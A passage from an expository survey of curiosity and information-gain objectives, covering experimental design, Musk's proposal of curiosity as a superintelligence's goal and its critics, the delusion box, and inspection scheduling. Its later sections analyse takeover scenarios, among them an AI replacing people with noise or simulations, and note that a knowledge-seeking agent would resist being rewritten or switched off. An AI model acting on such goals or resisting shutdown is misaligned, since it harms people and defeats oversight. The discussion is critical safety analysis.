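This reward uses nearly the same quantities as Learning Progress Monitoring but reverses the sign, so it rewards the agent when a prediction is worse than expected rather than better. Zarifis and colleagues argue that subtracting the expected error keeps the policy away from errors that never go away, but their simulations did not include a television. A source whose errors vary would probably still produce some reward, because the formula keeps the errors above b and sets those below it to zero.

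There are fewer results for agents based on language models. Amayuelas and colleagues ran no experiments to support their case for curious agents, but they mention WorldLLM, a system that keeps a list of hypotheses in plain English and revises them as it acts. Raw prediction error was the best reward in WorldLLM's tests, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. They also cite Elmoznino and colleagues, who trained a policy to maximize the learning progress of a fixed model that learns only from the text in its context. This worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment, but most of what people want agents to do requires changing it.

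### Experiments with people

Hou and colleagues were inspired by psychology. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let people choose freely among several learning activities, one of which was random and so impossible to learn. People used their success rate to avoid activities that were too easy, and the models that best fitted their choices included learning progress as well as success rate.

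Poli, Meyer and Mars, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found something similar with noisy but learnable sequences. People stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there. When they moved on, both the progress they expected and the novelty of what they saw influenced where they went.

People don't always judge their progress well, though. In a 2014 experiment reported in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space on intrinsically motivated exploration*, players rated how much they had improved at various games. Their ratings barely correlated with their real improvement (r = 0.10) but clearly correlated with their average performance (r = 0.58). The players had improved very little, so they had little progress to notice.

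Randomness can also distract people for a long time. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) had people search for rewards in an environment with one highly random region that contained none. People kept exploring that region, and a model that seeks novelty explained their choices better than one that seeks information. Ten and colleagues may have found a different result because their task was different. People can more easily notice that one activity on a short list never gets easier than that one part of a large, unfamiliar space never becomes more predictable.

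### When something learnable looks like noise

A reward that ignores noise can also have the opposite flaw and ignore something that is hard to predict but learnable. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot arm holding a bunch of keys, whose movements are extremely difficult to predict but not random. They use the example to show how an agent could get stuck playing with them. But if the robot's job will be to open doors, it should spend some time on the keys.

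Suppose the robot's network could learn to predict the keys after 10,000 tries but shows no improvement during the first 1,000. Each of the rewards above can then drop too early:

- **Disagreement** falls if all five models settle on the same vague guess, such as the average position of the keys. The models agree, and all of them are wrong.
- **Predicted variance** matches the average squared error, whatever the cause of that error. The network can find out how wrong it usually is about the keys long before it can predict them, and the reward is then zero.
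- **Learning progress** is zero for the first 1,000 tries, because there hasn't been any.
- **Curiosity-Critic** trains its critic on the error just after each update, since the final error is unknown. Once the critic has caught up, the reward is roughly the average improvement from a single update, which is tiny for anything the model learns slowly.

Bhaskara and Wang see an advantage in the fact that their critic's estimate also includes error the model could never remove, because the agent then doesn't waste time on things beyond its capacity. That is right for the code display in the table at the start, but early on the critic can't distinguish the code display from the keys.

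They also describe how the critic corrects an underestimate of the noise in some place. The reward there stays high, so the agent keeps coming back, and the extra visits raise the estimate. An overestimate isn't corrected this way, because the reward drops to zero, the agent stays away, and the critic gets hardly any new data that could correct it.

None of these experiments measured how often this happens, because the learnable parts, copying a digit or remembering a fixed pattern, were easy. Without any noise, Learning Progress Monitoring reached less of the car's range than the ensemble did, and the aleatoric mapping agent reached only a third of it. Both results may be signs of the problem, but they could also have other explanations, such as a poor choice of settings.

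Occasional random visits offer some protection. In the grid world, all the agents guided by a reward moved at random on 30% of their steps, which sometimes took them back to cells to which the critic had assigned a low value. Such visits waste time where there is only noise. They may not be enough for the keys, because occasional tries could take very long to add up to 10,000.

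## Simulation studies of measurement choice when the model is wrong

A robot that gives up on the keys too early could still learn to predict them if it kept trying. But some models stay wrong however much data they get, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data.

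Misspecification is a bigger problem for a learner that also picks its own data. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that such a learner uses its model both to choose measurements and to interpret the results, whereas someone who samples at random uses it only for interpretation. If the model is wrong, a learner that picks its own data may collect unhelpful data and then misread it.

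### A straight line fitted to a curve

Tang and colleagues simulated the kind of case MacKay had warned about. The true curve was y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², with a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The learner fitted a straight line to ten points it chose, and was scored by its mean squared error across the whole range. Over 20 runs, choosing points by information gain gave a larger average error than choosing them at random, though the difference varied a lot between runs. When the learner fitted a quadratic, the correct model, both methods ended with similar errors.

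A rough calculation that ignores the noise and the prior shows how an information-gain rule can lead to a poor fit. The straight line that fits best across the range is −1.67 + 2x, with a mean squared error of 5.7. The rule favours readings at the two ends, where the curve has the values −15 and 1, and the line through those points is −7 + 2x. This line matches the curve at the ends but is 8 too low in the middle, and its mean squared error is 34.1, six times that of the best line. With random points, the fitted line would approach the best line as more points were added. Two readings at −2.31 and 2.31 would have produced the best line exactly, but under the straight-line model they are less informative than readings at the ends.

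### Representative and de-amplifying points

Tang and colleagues split the error of a misspecified model into three parts:

error = misspecification bias + estimation error + 2 × interaction

The misspecification bias is the error of the best available fit, 5.7 in this example, and no data can reduce it. The estimation error, here 28.4, measures how far the learner's fit is from the best one. The interaction can add to the total or subtract from it. It averages zero for the straight line, but not necessarily for more complicated models.

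They use a bound on this error to derive two properties that chosen points should have besides being informative. The points should be representative, meaning that they resemble the inputs on which the model will make predictions. They should also be de-amplifying, meaning that the best fit at those points lies between the current fit and the truth. At x = 0, the current line is at −7, the best line at −1.67 and the curve at 1, so a reading there pulls the current line up towards the best one. At x = 4, the current line already agrees with the curve, so another reading there only holds it in place, 5.3 below the best line.

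Their first rule, R-I, multiplies the expected information gain by a factor that favours representative points:

1 − λ · (distance after the new point) / (distance before it)

The distance is between the points chosen so far and the inputs expected in use, and λ sets how much it matters. The second rule, R-IDeA, also favours points where the current fit is far from the best one. Nobody knows the best fit, so a second function stands in for it. The program trains that function to match the data while disagreeing with the current fit. There is a sensible reason for seeking large gaps: if the current fit is further from the best fit than the truth ever is, any reading has to pull it in the right direction. (Their theorem says that the best fit must then lie between the current fit and the truth. That doesn't follow, because the truth could be on either side of the best fit.)

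In the curve experiment, R-I beat both random choice and plain information gain, and R-IDeA did better still. R-IDeA also had the lowest error in two other tasks with wrong models, locating two signal sources and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug. Its points were the least representative in both tasks, so representativeness alone can't explain its low error.

When the model was right, the new rules reduced accuracy little or not at all. But to use them, the experimenter has to know where the model will be used and tune the rule. With λ at 0.25, R-IDeA did worse than random choice in the drug task but well in the signal task. With λ at 1, the results were reversed. An experimenter who had to pick λ before seeing any results could easily have picked the wrong value.

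### Outliers and wrong noise

The straight line had the wrong shape. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, studied models with the right shape whose readings are sometimes corrupted or whose noise differs from what the model assumes. Their remedy changes both uses of the model. In generalised Bayesian inference, a loss function replaces the likelihood:

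new belief ∝ prior · exp(−ω · loss)

The learning rate ω sets how much the data count. The main loss weights each reading in proportion to 1/√(1 + d²/c²), where d is its distance from what the learner expected and c is a tolerance, so more distant readings get less weight. With c = 2, a reading off by 2 gets a weight of 0.71, and one off by 20 gets 0.10. A generalised version of the information gain uses the same loss, so results that would look corrupted also count for less when the learner decides what to measure.

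In one task, the learner took a single blood sample from each of five patients to find out how fast the body absorbs and eliminates a drug. In the version with outliers, each reading had a 50% chance of being corrupted. The table shows how far the learner's predictions were from the true distribution, averaged over 100 runs (lower is better):

| Choice of measurement | Updating | Model right | Outliers | Wrong noise |
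|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Bayes' rule | 0.111 | 0.516 | 0.237 |
| Generalised information gain | Generalised | 0.348 | 0.367 | 0.204 |
| Information gain | Generalised | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.240 |
| Random | Generalised | 0.432 | 0.424 | 0.280 |

With outliers, the full method reduced the discrepancy by 29%. Most of that reduction came from the generalised updating, since combining it with ordinary information gain already brought the discrepancy to 0.399. When the model was right, the full method tripled the discrepancy. Barlas and colleagues had set ω to 0.2, which makes the learner update slowly on its data. A larger ω did much better when the model was right and often worse when it was wrong, so the experimenter has to guess beforehand how trustworthy the readings will be.

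With the right model, the generalised method did much less harm when the learner had 30 readings to locate two hidden objects. It raised the discrepancy only from 0.0001 to 0.001, and with outliers it lowered the discrepancy from 0.124 to 0.039. It gave no improvement when only the noise level was wrong. In a linear regression task, the generalised method did better even in the "well-specified" condition, with 0.077 against 0.134. But the prior there was badly wrong, with some true coefficients nine or ten standard deviations from its centre, so this condition doesn't properly test how much robustness worsens results when everything is right.

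Another task was to learn a simulated shopper's preferences from ten comparisons between baskets of goods. With the same generalised updating, random comparisons gave a lower prediction error than ordinary information gain when the model was right (0.131 against 0.169) and when there were outliers (0.155 against 0.189). When the noise was wrong, the two did about equally well. The differences are at most about two standard errors, but information gain strikingly had no advantage even with the right model. Each comparison involves six quantities (three goods in each basket), so the program may have failed to find the most informative pairs. Tang and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of the information gain also worsened its results in their signal task.

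Barlas and colleagues also retested R-IDeA, which did worse than plain information gain in the regression task with outliers (0.721 against 0.548). R-IDeA chooses its points differently but still updates by Bayes' rule, so an outlier keeps its full influence. It therefore seems better suited to a model with the wrong shape, while generalised inference seems better suited to bad readings, although they did not test models with the wrong shape.

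### A limited budget of model error

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of measurements as a game against nature, without specifying in advance what is wrong with the model. The experimenter commits to a way of choosing measurements, and nature then changes the true process to make the results as uninformative as possible. Without a limit, nature would make every measurement worthless by making the results unrelated to the unknown quantity. The paper therefore caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true process and the model, averaged over the measurements that the experimenter might choose.

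The solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1, which falls as nature's budget grows. The experimenter should update with a weakened likelihood:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) · p(y | θ)^α

Take an A/B test, in which a company shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and counts how many buy something. With α = 0.1, a hundred visitors count as ten. The robust information gain from a single reading with Gaussian noise is

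½ log₂(1 + α · s²/n²)

which is the earlier formula with the noise variance n² raised to n²/α.

By this formula, α lowers the gain from every single reading but never changes their order, which limits what the method can correct. Suppose the model again treats the scatter of the noisy well gauge as ignorance, with s² set to 100 and n² to 1. That gauge then ranks first for every α, because α expresses distrust of the whole model, not of its estimate for that gauge in particular. The choice can change when the experimenter plans several readings together or when the results are not Gaussian.

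The tests used 10,000 simulated experiments with a straight line and with an A/B test. In both, the model had the right average behaviour but understated how much the results vary. These are the errors in the estimated parameters:

| α | Line, random design | Line, best design | A/B test, random design | A/B test, best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
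| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

For the straight line, ordinary information gain cut the error by more than half even though the model was wrong, and the robust version improved on it by only 4%. The true relationship was a straight line, so the ends were still good places to measure. How much a wrong model harms an information-gain rule therefore depends on whether the model's mistake changes where the useful measurements are.

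In the A/B test, the robust method reduced the error by about a third. But in a run with 100 visitors, for every α up to 0.147, it showed all of them the same version of the page. This gave a low average error in the simulation, probably because the true purchase rates were drawn from the experimenter's prior, which made that prior a good guide to the untested version. A company that doubted its prior would get no data on that version.

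None of these tests used a correct model, so they don't measure how much the protection hurts performance when it isn't needed. The paper warns that the method may be too conservative. The update rule suggests how large the loss could be. With α = 0.056, the learner gives 18 readings the weight of one, so it would need 18 times as many to become as confident as it would without the protection. How to adjust α as data come in is still an open problem.

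### When the instrument is a person

Sometimes the measurements are a person's answers to questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) consider a household robot that must learn how its owner wants it to move, such as how fast and how far from obstacles. It shows the owner two movements, asks which is better, and infers from the answer how much the owner cares about each feature.

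A popular way to choose the questions, called volume removal, looks for the one whose answer should rule out the most hypotheses about the owner's preferences. If the robot gives the possible answers the probabilities p₁ and p₂, a question's score is

1 − p₁² − p₂²

The score is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. This happens when the question divides the hypotheses in half, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that it also always happens when the two movements are identical and the owner can only guess. They argue that the method works in practice because the search usually stops at another question before it finds such a pair. It may still ask the owner to choose between similar speeds, such as 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

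Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when answering. For identical movements, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A question that every possible owner would answer with certainty, half of them one way and half the other, is worth 1 bit. The rule therefore favours easy questions without a separate term for easiness.

The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 for a real robot arm reaching around obstacles. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In both simulated tasks, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that they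 could not tell apart. Afterwards, participants compared the movements that the robot had learned from each set of answers, and in both simulations they preferred those from information gain. The researchers left the real arm out of that comparison because computing its movements would have taken too long. The groups were small, but the results agree with simulations in which learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks.

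Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on an accurate model of how people choose. Suppose the robot assumes that half of possible owners would pick the first movement 95% of the time and the other half only 5%. It would then calculate that the question yields 0.71 bits of information. If people can barely see the difference between the movements, and the true figures are 55% and 45%, the question yields only 0.007 bits. The robot still asks it, and a single answer raises its confidence in one set of preferences from 50% to 95%, when it should rise only to 55%.

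## Arguments over curiosity as the final goal of a powerful AI

Designers use the rewards described so far as a means to an end, such as a robot that learns to see or a classifier that needs fewer labels. In 2023 Elon Musk proposed making curiosity the final goal of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because he thought it would choose to keep humanity around. Nobody has built such a system, so both sides rely on arguments and a few idealized models rather than experiments.

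Musk, who had just launched his company xAI, reasoned that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than people (Fortune, 2023). Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes two more of Musk's reasons: anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and a system trained to be good might flip into its opposite. Musk called the second the Waluigi problem, after Luigi's villainous double in the Super Mario games.

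Alexander shares the worry about whose morality to use, but points out that someone who makes an AI maximally curious has also chosen its values. He adds that if training can turn a goal into its opposite, it could do the same to curiosity and produce an AI that prefers dull things like moon dust to interesting ones like cities.

### How the proposal has changed

In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Musk named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for AI, and repeated his claim that humanity is more interesting than its absence. He gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that humans will not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so the best they can do is try to give it the right values. He argued that an AI with xAI's mission, to understand the universe, would want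 to see where humanity goes, because eliminating people would gain it only a few more identical robots and lose it the information that humanity's future would have provided. He added that these are probabilities and that he can't be certain.

SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, still uses this language. Its stated mission includes understanding the "true nature of the universe" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*), and it advertises a "truth-seeking" AI model in its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

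In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) reports that Musk told employees in August 2026 that AI will inevitably become impossible to control, and that his company must therefore build it first. Landymore objects that if nobody can control it, it shouldn't matter who builds it. The February interview suggests that it could matter, because the builder might be able to set the AI's values before losing control. The argument for building it first would then depend heavily on whether curiosity is a good value to set.

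### What counts as interesting

An AI that seeks surprise would value people as a source of unpredictability, but they aren't the best source. If it can narrow a person's next word to ten equally likely candidates, that word has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, while a word drawn at random from a 50,000-word dictionary has 15.6 bits. Alexander likewise argues that humans may be more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than humans, so an AI that behaved well in training might eventually want to replace people with noise.

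An AI that seeks information gain would prefer people to noise, at least for a while. But its total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, and the formula for the well gauges shows that after a million readings of a fixed quantity, the next one adds less than a millionth of a bit. Alexander compares such an AI to scientists who have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

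Musk could reply that people keep doing new things, but whether this helps depends on what the AI is trying to learn. If it is trying to learn the laws that govern human behavior, it can finish learning them, and it will treat whatever they leave to chance as noise. If it is trying to learn everything that happens, it will always get new information from human actions, but it will also get new information from every frame of static.

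The AI would need some standard for which facts are worth having in order to prefer human history to static. Human curiosity has such a standard, which is why people will follow a stranger's divorce for weeks but never wonder how many grains of sand are in a bucket. The standard reflects what people care about, so specifying it is probably about as hard as specifying human values. Musk had proposed curiosity partly to avoid having to specify those values.

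A curious AI might also mistreat people it finds interesting. Alexander suggests that it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. The theory of experiments supports this concern, because an intervention can often distinguish between explanations that passive observation can't.

### Comparing people with the alternatives

Musk mostly compares people with rocks and identical robots, but Patel asked how people compare with whatever else an AI could turn them into. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (TheZvi, 2026), arguing that an AI that maximizes interest will consider every possible use of its resources, including robots that all differ from one another. Musk is right that a millionth identical robot would teach the AI very little, but one more human after the first eight billion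 might not teach it much either.

He also has a point that an AI that had spread through the solar system would lose little by leaving the Earth alone, since the planet catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But a maximizer would still take that light if it could learn more by using it for something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument about truth in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths.

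Alexander predicts that the AI would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations, most of them crude. The idealized agents from the proofs would have less reason to do this. They already know everything that their hypotheses imply, so they would learn nothing from a simulation and would have to observe real people to find out which hypothesis about people is right. Such an agent would avoid destroying people while it still had a lot to learn from them. This is probably the best argument for Musk's conclusion, but the agent would spare people only until it had learned enough, and only as many as it needed to observe. A real AI with limited computing power could also learn from simulations, which weakens the argument further.

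Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. But people protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, and it isn't clear that curiosity alone would have been enough.

### Whether training could produce this goal

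Alexander doubts that developers could make an AI maximally curious, as the argument so far has assumed. Reinforcement learning rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior during training. An AI that uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons may seem to have the curiosity its developers intended, but its actual goal may be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could be most certain of that if the solar system were empty. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because they would add complications.

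Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot, Grok. After xAI instructed it not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode is good evidence that xAI could not reliably get the behavior it asked for. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence's goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that how an AI talks early on is a poor guide to what it will pursue later.

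Even an AI that cared about scientific truth might not be honest with people or care about them. Patel mentioned the physicists who did excellent work for the Nazis and the Soviet Union. He also worried that an AI might design a rocket engine that humans can't check and lie about how it did it. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics. A test flight can show whether the engine works, but not whether the AI told its engineers the truth.

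Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and later order it to stop, whereas an AI that was maximally curious from the start might ignore an order to stop. Musk would presumably answer that a superintelligence won't follow human orders for long anyway.

### The delusion box

The strongest formal argument for making knowledge an agent's goal is that the agent then has no reason to deceive itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent programs it to show. They asked what four kinds of idealized agent would do with it.

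A reward-maximizing agent sets the box to show the highest possible reward forever. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5, it does this once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − 0.5), or two-thirds, and possibly sooner. An agent whose goal is to observe something, such as a finished bridge, uses the box to show itself the bridge. In the model, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If building the bridge takes ten steps and creating the illusion takes three, the agent will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists. An agent rewarded for correct predictions makes the box show something predictable, so it no longer observes the real world.

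The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, is rewarded for ruling out possible worlds. It maximizes −ρ(h), which means minimizing ρ(h), the total prior weight of all the worlds that fit its history h. Suppose that worlds with a box have a total weight of 1/4 and the true world has a weight of 1/1,000. If the agent programs the box, every world with a box produces the same observations, so watching them can never bring ρ(h) below 1/4. Real observations can bring it down to 1/1,000, so the agent has to observe the real world to maximize its reward.

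The model makes the strong assumptions that the agent has unlimited computing power, the world follows a computable program without randomness, and nothing outside the box can read the program in it. It also assumes that the agent has explored enough to believe the box probably exists. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", not as theorems. Their statement about knowledge-seeking is only that an agent that already knows how the world will respond to its actions will not use the box consistently. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* supports this with a proof that the learning agent becomes optimal in the long run for a class of planning horizons.

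The assumption that nothing is random hides a serious weakness. The Square agent maximized a reward of −ρ(h) in the browser demonstration described earlier, and it sat beside a noisy tile and never left. So the agent that wouldn't fool itself with the box would still watch static. An agent rewarded for information gain avoids both problems, because it learns nothing from static or from a show it wrote itself.

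Other goals can also remove the temptation. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants people to be healthy then gains nothing from a picture of healthy people it knows is fake. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The delusion box is therefore a good reason to prefer knowledge to reward as a goal, but a weak reason to prefer knowledge to human health.

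Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for building general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. This conclusion is about whether the agent pursues its goal properly and doesn't cover what happens to people. In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The knowledge-seeker tries to prevent this, because after a rewrite it could no longer choose its actions intelligently. It would have the same reason to resist a person who wanted to switch it off.

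### Dark rooms and dull worlds

The dark-room problem in neuroscience resembles the case of the agent that blinds itself to improve its predictions. Under the free energy principle, a theory associated with Karl Friston, living things act to keep their surprise low in the long run. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that if this were really the aim, "you would stay in a dark room and never come out".

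Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that most animals would find being shut in a dark room highly surprising, because evolution and experience have led them to expect other things, such as not going hungry. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might not find it surprising.

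Suppose an animal's built-in expectations give darkness a probability of 1% and divide the rest equally among 64 other scenes. Each moment in the dark has a surprisal of 6.6 bits and each moment outside about 6.0, so the animal does better outside. But this holds only if the expectations stay fixed. If the animal could learn to expect darkness, the surprisal of darkness would fall towards zero and the animal would do better in the dark.

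*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* says the problem is easy to dismiss by appealing to the agent's model, which seems fair for animals. But for an AI, someone would have to decide which situations it should permanently expect, and that amounts to choosing its goals. A reward for low uncertainty alone doesn't include that choice.

A powerful AI also wouldn't need to find a dark room, because it could make its surroundings dull, as in Alexander's example of an emptied solar system. Mowshowitz similarly observes that the easiest answer to where humanity will go is "nowhere".

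Rewarding an agent for reducing uncertainty, instead of for having little of it, helps only if the reward concerns something the agent can't change. Suppose a room contains four lamps, each equally likely to be on or off, and the agent hasn't looked yet. These are the results of four things it could do, in bits:

| What the agent does | Uncertainty left about the lamps now | Sum of all falls in that uncertainty | Information about how the lamps were at the start |
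|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Switches them all off without looking | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Looks, then ten times sets them at random and looks again | 0 | 44 | 4 |

An agent rewarded for low uncertainty gets the same reward for switching the lamps off as for looking at them. The same is true of an agent rewarded for each fall in its uncertainty about the lamps' current state, but it does best by setting them at random over and over, like the agent with the remote control. Only the reward in the last column is for learning alone. An AI with that kind of reward couldn't learn how people live by getting rid of them. But once it had learned all it could, its reward would be zero whether or not people were still there.

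## Where an uncertainty-reducing monitor looks

People can use the same objective to decide where to send inspectors. A regulator or a water company usually has more things to watch than it can check, so it needs a rule for allocating inspections. "Check whatever we are least sure about" sounds sensible. Apart from the findings of named studies, the results below are derived from the definitions above using invented numbers, not observed in real monitors.

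### Information and harm

Suppose a monitor watches two systems. System A's failure rate is unknown, so the monitor starts with a uniform prior over it. Each failure of A causes a loss of 1. System B rarely fails, but each failure causes a loss of 1,000. The monitor's beliefs about B's failure rate follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and is what a uniform prior becomes after 98 uses without a failure.

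One inspection shows whether one use of a system fails. A is the same case as the unknown coin, so inspecting it has an expected gain of 0.279 bits. The forecast for B has an entropy of 0.0808 bits, of which 0.0747 would remain even if the true failure rate were known, so the expected gain is only 0.0061 bits.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate | 50% | 1% |
| Cost of a failure | 1 | 1,000 |
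| Expected harm per use | 0.5 | 10 |
| Expected information gain | 0.279 bits | 0.0061 bits |

An information-gain rule therefore scores A about 46 times as high as B, although B's expected harm is 20 times as great. The gain from A shrinks only slowly as the monitor learns A's failure rate. If about half of the inspected uses fail, the monitor inspects A roughly 115 times before it first inspects B. A rule that maximizes expected surprisal would never choose B, because A's expected surprisal would stay close to 1 bit.

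The cost of a failure doesn't affect expected information gain, so B's would still be 0.0061 bits if each of its failures cost a billion.

### What an inspection is worth to a decision

The monitor could instead always inspect the system with the highest expected harm. That isn't quite right either, because an inspection reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, the amount by which a decision-maker expects to do better with an observation than without it. For a decision d, an observation y and a payoff U, it is

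VOI = E_y [ max_d E(U | d, y) ] − max_d E(U | d)

In the first term, the decision-maker sees the result before picking the best decision, while in the second they must pick without it. The difference is zero if the same decision is best after every possible result, as with the light-bulb test that can't change what the factory ships. The difference is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the result, though the inspection may cost more than the result is worth.

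Suppose the operator can either keep each system running or switch it off. If each use of A brings a benefit of 2, running A is the best choice whatever its failure rate, because a failure subtracts only 1. Knowing the rate exactly would therefore be worth nothing to the operator, even though the first inspection provides 0.279 bits of information.

Each use of B has a benefit of 15 and an expected harm of 10, so the operator runs it for now. If an inspected use fails, the expected failure rate rises to 2/101, or about 2%, and the expected harm to 19.8. The operator then switches B off and avoids an expected net loss of 4.8 on each later use. The inspected use has a 1% chance of failing, so the inspection is worth 0.048 per later use. Over 10,000 later uses, it is worth 480 if the operator would otherwise learn nothing more about B.

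Inspections aren't always worth more where the stakes are higher, though. If each use of A brought a benefit of only 0.5, exactly its expected harm, an inspection of A would be worth 0.083 per later use, more than an inspection of B. Failures of A do little harm, but the choice of whether to use A would be so close that any inspection result would decide it.

Two inspections can also have value together even if one alone has none. If each use of B brings a benefit of 25, a single failure isn't enough to make the operator switch B off, so one inspection has no value. But two failures out of two would raise the expected harm to 29.4, so two inspections together have a little value. A program that evaluates inspections one at a time would never make the first.

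The calculation also requires a list of possible decisions and a payoff for each, which a monitor may not have. Using bits in place of payoffs is reasonable for a scientist like Lindley's, who only wants to know more, but it works poorly for a monitor when one kind of failure is already known to be a thousand times as bad as another.

### Quantities that drift

So far the failure rates have stayed fixed, so the monitor eventually finishes learning them. But most things worth monitoring change. Machines wear out, and a street full of parked cars yesterday may be empty today.

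Suppose a monitor tracks three quantities that drift at random. The variance of its estimate of each quantity grows by q per period, where q is 1 for the first, 4 for the second and 5 for the third. The monitor can take one reading per period, and each reading is exact, so it resets the variance for that quantity to zero.

If it always reads the most uncertain unit, it reads every unit at about the same variance, L. A unit reaches L after L/q periods, so the number of visits is proportional to q. The three units get 10%, 40% and 50% of the readings. (This treats time as continuous. With three units and whole periods, rounding changes the shares to about 11%, 44% and 44%, but it matters less when there are many units of each kind.)

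Minimizing the average variance leads to different shares. A unit that gets a share f of the readings gets one every 1/f periods. In between, its variance climbs from zero to q/f, so it averages q/(2f). If w is the harm that each unit of variance does, the total to minimize is

Σ w · q / (2f), where the shares f add up to 1

At the minimum, moving a sliver of attention from one unit to another can't help, so the derivative wq/(2f²) has to be the same for every unit. This gives

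f ∝ √(w · q)

With equal weights, the shares are proportional to √1, √4 and √5. Here is how this compares with always reading the most uncertain unit and with simply taking turns:

| Rule | Shares of the readings | Average variance, summed over units | Highest variance reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 33%, 33%, 33% | 15 | 15 |
| Most uncertain first | 10%, 40%, 50% | 15 | 10 |
| Square root | 19%, 38%, 43% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

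Measured by average variance, always reading the most uncertain unit is no better than ignoring uncertainty. For n units, both rules give a total of n · Σq/2, whatever the drift rates. Cohen and Shenker's *Replication Strategies in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks* reports the same pattern for a network where computers find files by asking one another at random. Keeping equally many copies of every file gave the same average search performance as keeping copies in proportion to demand, and every strategy in between did better.

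Reading the most uncertain unit first gives the lowest peak uncertainty, so it is a good rule for someone who cares about the worst case. *Optimal Minimax Mobile Sensor Scheduling Over a Network* (2020) proves a related result for a sensor that travels between targets. For a given route and cycle time, the largest uncertainty is smallest when every target reaches the same peak.

Weighting errors by harm widens the difference between the two rules. If errors about the slowest unit do 20 times as much harm as errors about the others, the square-root rule raises that unit's share of readings from 19% to 51%. Always reading the most uncertain unit still gives it 10%, and the total harm is nearly three times as high as under the square-root rule.

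Always reading the unit with the highest variance times weight makes visits proportional to wq instead of its square root, which favors units with high wq too much. In *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems*, Dance and Silander (2017) simulated a case with ten drifting quantities and one noisy reading per period. Uncertainty about one quantity was weighted eleven times as heavily as uncertainty about any other. The highest-weighted-variance rule read that quantity too often and the rest too rarely, while taking turns read it too rarely. With exact readings, the formulas above would give it 55% of the readings under the highest-weighted-variance rule, 10% under taking turns and 27% under the square-root rule.

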